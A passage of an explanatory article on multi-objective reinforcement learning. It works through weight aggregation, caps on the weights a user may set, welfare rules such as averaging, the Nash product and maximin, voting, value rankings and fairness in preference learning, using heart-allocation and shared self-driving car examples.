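| Transplant rate, biologically disadvantaged patients | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Transplant rate, socio-economically disadvantaged patients | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Distance travelled per donor heart | 0.04 | 0.04 |

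A weighted sum with each person's own weights correctly predicted 75.8% of that person's answers to ten further questions. Three language models that were also given people's written explanations did no better. People disagreed more than the averages show, however. For biologically disadvantaged patients, whose blood type or antibodies make a match harder to find, the standard deviation is larger than the average.

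Zilberstein and colleagues then trained an allocation policy for the average weights. The policy learned to imitate an expert, a program that allocates past hearts with full knowledge of what happened next. In a simulation with data from 2019, it achieved 95% of the expert's utility, compared with 66% for the current American rules. It beat those rules on every objective except distance, so people with very different weights could agree to replace the rules with it. The weights matter more when the policy is compared with one that always picks the patient who would gain the most life years. That alternative gained slightly more life years per donor (10.21 against 10.10), but gave transplants to 60.8% of socio-economically disadvantaged patients instead of 66.2%. Choosing between the two takes a value judgement, which here came from respondents recruited through academic communities, not from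 the waiting list.

Other groups largely reject weighted sums. *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026) reports interviews with eleven stakeholders about the energy supply of a campus. Most of them ranked economic performance highest, but they largely rejected adding up the weighted objectives once they saw what it implied. They did not want a good result on one objective to make up fully for a bad result on another, so even carefully set linear sliders would have misrepresented their preferences.

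### Limits on permitted weights

*Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) trains a truck-driving policy that takes weights on safety, time and energy as input. A haulage company with access to those weights could put almost everything on time, leaving little weight on the safety of everyone else on the road. Deschamps and colleagues note that what a user wants can conflict with the norms a system ought to follow, and that methods that learn only the user's preferences leave those norms out.

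The simplest limit is a cap on the weight. In the driving example, A is best only when the weight on speed is above 0.71, so a cap of 0.7 rules it out. But the cap works only while the other policies stay the same. If a recall removes B, A becomes the best policy from a weight of 0.54 up, and an owner who sets the weight to 0.6 gets a car with a safety score of 1 while staying under the cap.

A minimum outcome is more robust. If the regulator requires a safety score of at least 6, a hurried owner gets B before the recall and C after it. The regulator must then measure actual safety instead of reading a setting, and must specify whether the minimum applies to the average trip or to every trip. Deschamps and colleagues mention shielding, which uses formal logic to enforce chosen properties on a learned policy, but when they wrote, it existed only for a single objective.

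Strict limits also have a drawback, because someone driving an injured passenger to hospital has a good reason to want A. Regulators might allow an override that the car records, so that the driver has to justify using it afterwards.

### One car, several residents

Suppose the residents of a building share one car and must agree on one policy. Some give speed a weight of 0.9 and the rest give it 0.1.

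| Policy | Utility at weight 0.9 | Utility at weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9.1 | 1.9 |
| B | 7.8 | 6.2 |
| C | 4.4 | 7.6 |
| D | 1.9 | 9.1 |
| E | 5.9 | 5.1 |

Zilberstein and colleagues averaged their respondents' weights, and the residents could do the same. If a share p of them favours speed, the average weight is 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p. The best policy at that weight is D when p is below 33%, B when p is between 33% and about 77%, and A when p is higher. Because the utilities are linear, the best policy at the average weight also has the highest average utility. Moving from B to A raises each speed-minded resident's utility by 1.3 and lowers each other resident's by 4.3, from 6.2 to 1.9. Above about 77%, the speed-minded residents' total gain exceeds the others' total loss.

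If we choose the policy whose worst-off resident does best, we get B for any mixture of residents, since the lowest utility is 6.2 under B and at most 5.1 under any other policy. This rule protects the minority, but it takes no account of how many residents are in each group. With 99 speed-minded residents and one cautious one, it gives up a total gain of 128.7 for the 99 to spare one person a loss of 4.3.

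A third option is to maximise the product of everyone's utilities, which economists call Nash social welfare. This penalises very low utilities without letting the worst-off person alone determine the choice, and it switches from B to A only when 88% favour speed. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Tian and Peng, 2022) introduced this rule to the field and proved that even approximately maximising expected Nash social welfare is computationally intractable in general.

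With a majority vote, the residents get A if more than half of them favour speed, and D otherwise. B never wins, although it is the only policy that gives both groups more than 6. A points system does not reliably select B either. In a Borda count, each voter gives no points to their last choice, one to the next, and so on. With A to D on the ballot and 60% favouring speed, A wins with an average of 1.8 points per voter to B's 1.6. If E is also on the ballot, B wins by 2.6 to 2.4, although no resident would choose E over B. Whoever draws up the list of options can therefore change the winner.

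### Comparing one person's loss with another's

Each rule relies on a different assumption about what we can compare between people.

| Rule | D | C | B | A | What it compares between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | below 33% | never | 33–77% | above 77% | Sizes of gains and losses |
| Majority vote | below 50% | never | never | above 50% | Nothing beyond each person's ranking |
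| Highest product | below 18% | 18–26% | 26–88% | above 88% | Proportional gains, from an agreed zero |
| Best for the worst-off | never | never | any mixture | never | Levels of utility |

(The percentages are the shares of residents who favour speed.)

Averaging treats one point of utility as worth the same to everybody. Making each person's weights sum to one gives everyone the same total weight, but it doesn't guarantee that a point is worth the same to each of them. If the cautious residents are frail and have twice as much at stake in every trip, their utilities should be twice as large, and the switch to A moves from 77% to 87%. This change does not affect the product rule, because doubling one person's utilities doubles the product for every policy. However, the product rule depends on where zero lies, and adding 10 to every utility moves its switch from 88% to 81%. Voting does not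 compare utilities between people, so its result does not reflect that the minority would lose over three times as much per person as the majority would gain.

The non-voting rules all fit on one scale given by the formula ((1/n) Σ uᵢ^q)^(1/q), where uᵢ is person i's utility and n is the number of people. The formula gives the average utility when q = 1, approaches the geometric mean (which ranks policies as the product does) as q approaches 0, and approaches the lowest utility as q falls towards minus infinity. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) studies this family and points out that each q stands for a different idea of welfare and can lead to vastly different outcomes for the people involved. One number is easier to state than many weights, but someone still has to choose it.

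A fairness rule also sets weights, even if no one looks at them. Maximising the product of utilities is the same as maximising the sum of their logarithms, so a small change in utility uᵢ counts in proportion to 1/uᵢ. Under B, a small gain to a cautious resident counts 1.26 times as much as the same gain to a speed-minded one (7.8/6.2), and under A, 4.8 times. *FairDICE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of connection to learn policies for a chosen welfare rule from recorded data. In a small navigation task, it found its own weights for three objectives, and shifting them in any direction lowered the product.

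Aiming for equality alone can make everyone worse off. Policy E has the smallest gap between the two groups, at 5.9 and 5.1, but both groups prefer B. In *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Rewards*, Blandin and Kash (2024) found that earlier methods could achieve equality by lowering some groups' qualifications, so they call for a "no-harm" principle. In *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance*, Michailidis applies Lorenz dominance to objectives that represent groups. This criterion avoids the mistake of aiming for equality alone. With one resident of each kind, it ranks B above all four other policies.

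People may also misreport their weights. *Beyond Predictions* (2025), a framework that learns a separate reward model for each stakeholder, assumes that nobody does so with hostile intent. In the building, even a modest exaggeration can change how the car drives. If 78% of residents favour speed and everyone reports honestly, the average weight is 0.72 and the car drives like A. If the other residents report 0 instead of 0.1, the average falls to 0.70 and the car drives like B. The residents could use the median weight instead, which does not change when someone with a low weight reports an even lower one, but in this building the median always produces the majority's favourite policy.

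When people do not have to share a policy, it may be better not to combine their weights. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) groups people with similar priorities and learns one set of weights and one policy for each group. If the two kinds of resident had their own cars, they would get A and D. The method assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means and differ only in how much it matters to them. This assumption would fail here if some residents took "safety" to include pedestrians and others did not.

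### Ranking the values first

Designers can also fix an order of values before any learning starts. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, take a ranked list of moral values as given and design the rewards so that an agent is certain to learn the behaviour that fits the ranking. The agent's own goal, such as arriving, is one of the values. In an earlier version, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, insist that this goal may never rank first, and describe three steps:

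1. Compute the policies that are best for some positive weights.
2. Pick the one that does best on the top value, using the second value only to break ties, and so on down the list.
3. Find the smallest weights that make this policy optimal, with the weight on the agent's own goal fixed at 1.

When safety is ranked above speed, the second step picks driving policy D. For D to beat B, the weight s on safety must satisfy 1 + 10s > 8 + 6s, so s > 1.75. The third step therefore sets the weight on safety slightly above 1.75 and the weight on speed to 1.

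Their own test was a small grid on which a car must reach its destination without hitting pedestrians or driving over bumps. Safety came first, comfort second and arrival last. The method found a policy with no penalties for safety or comfort and a score of 6 for arrival, compared with 10 for a policy that optimised only for arrival. The weights were 1 for arrival, 0.75 for comfort and 0.55 for safety. Anyone who read these weights as priorities would conclude that arrival mattered most, although it ranked last. The penalties for accidents were already so large that small weights were enough. Publishing the weights without the rewards would mislead the public about the values behind them.

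A strict ranking can also force extreme trade-offs. If a new policy scored 9 on speed and 9.99 on safety, the method would still choose D, giving up 8 points of speed for 0.01 points of safety, and the weight on safety would have to be more than 800 times the weight on speed. Computation also limits the method. With seven objectives and about 820,000 states, it took 4.8 hours, nearly all in the first step. The guarantee applies only to the ranking the method is given. The 2026 paper reports that the learned behaviour changes with the order of the values, so whoever supplies the order makes the main ethical decision.

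### Building fairness into the comparisons

Siddique, Sinha and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multi-Objective Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, build a fairness rule into learning from comparisons. A teacher compares two short runs, and the method assumes that the teacher prefers the run that scores higher on a welfare function. It learns a reward for each objective from these comparisons, then trains a policy to maximise the same welfare function.

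The workshop version by Siddique, Sinha and Cao (2023), *Fairness in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, uses the generalised Gini function, which sorts the utilities from lowest to highest, multiplies them by 1, ½, ¼ and so on, and adds them up. For one resident of each kind, B scores 6.2 + 7.8/2 = 10.1 and A scores 1.9 + 9.1/2 = 6.45. Halving the weights is a strong assumption in larger groups, because among ten people the two worst-off carry 75% of the total weight.

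In one experiment, the agent managed two endangered species, sea otters and the abalone they eat. The method achieved higher welfare and a more even balance between the species than standard preference learning or reinforcement learning on known rewards. We would expect this, because it was the only one of the three methods designed to optimize that welfare function. In another experiment, the goal was balanced amounts of gold, gems and stones, although a stone was worth only 0.4 of a gem. The mathematics treats each objective like a person with a claim to equal treatment. That is reasonable when the objectives represent species or residents, but it has no obvious moral basis when they represent stones.

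Simulated teachers supplied the answers in both versions. The 2026 study made some of them short-sighted or inconsistent, and the method still balanced efficiency and equity. A real teacher might reject the welfare function itself, and the program would then treat principled answers as mistakes. Because the function is symmetric, swapping the two learned rewards leaves every predicted answer unchanged, so the comparisons alone cannot show which reward belongs to the otters. Siddique, Li and Cao (2025), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, drop the single fixed preference and learn a set of fair policies for users with different preferences, but the designer still defines what counts as fair.

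Deschamps and colleagues looked for four features in existing algorithms: attention to the user, adaptation to changing preferences, respect for norms, and awareness of other agents. None of the methods they classified had more than two.
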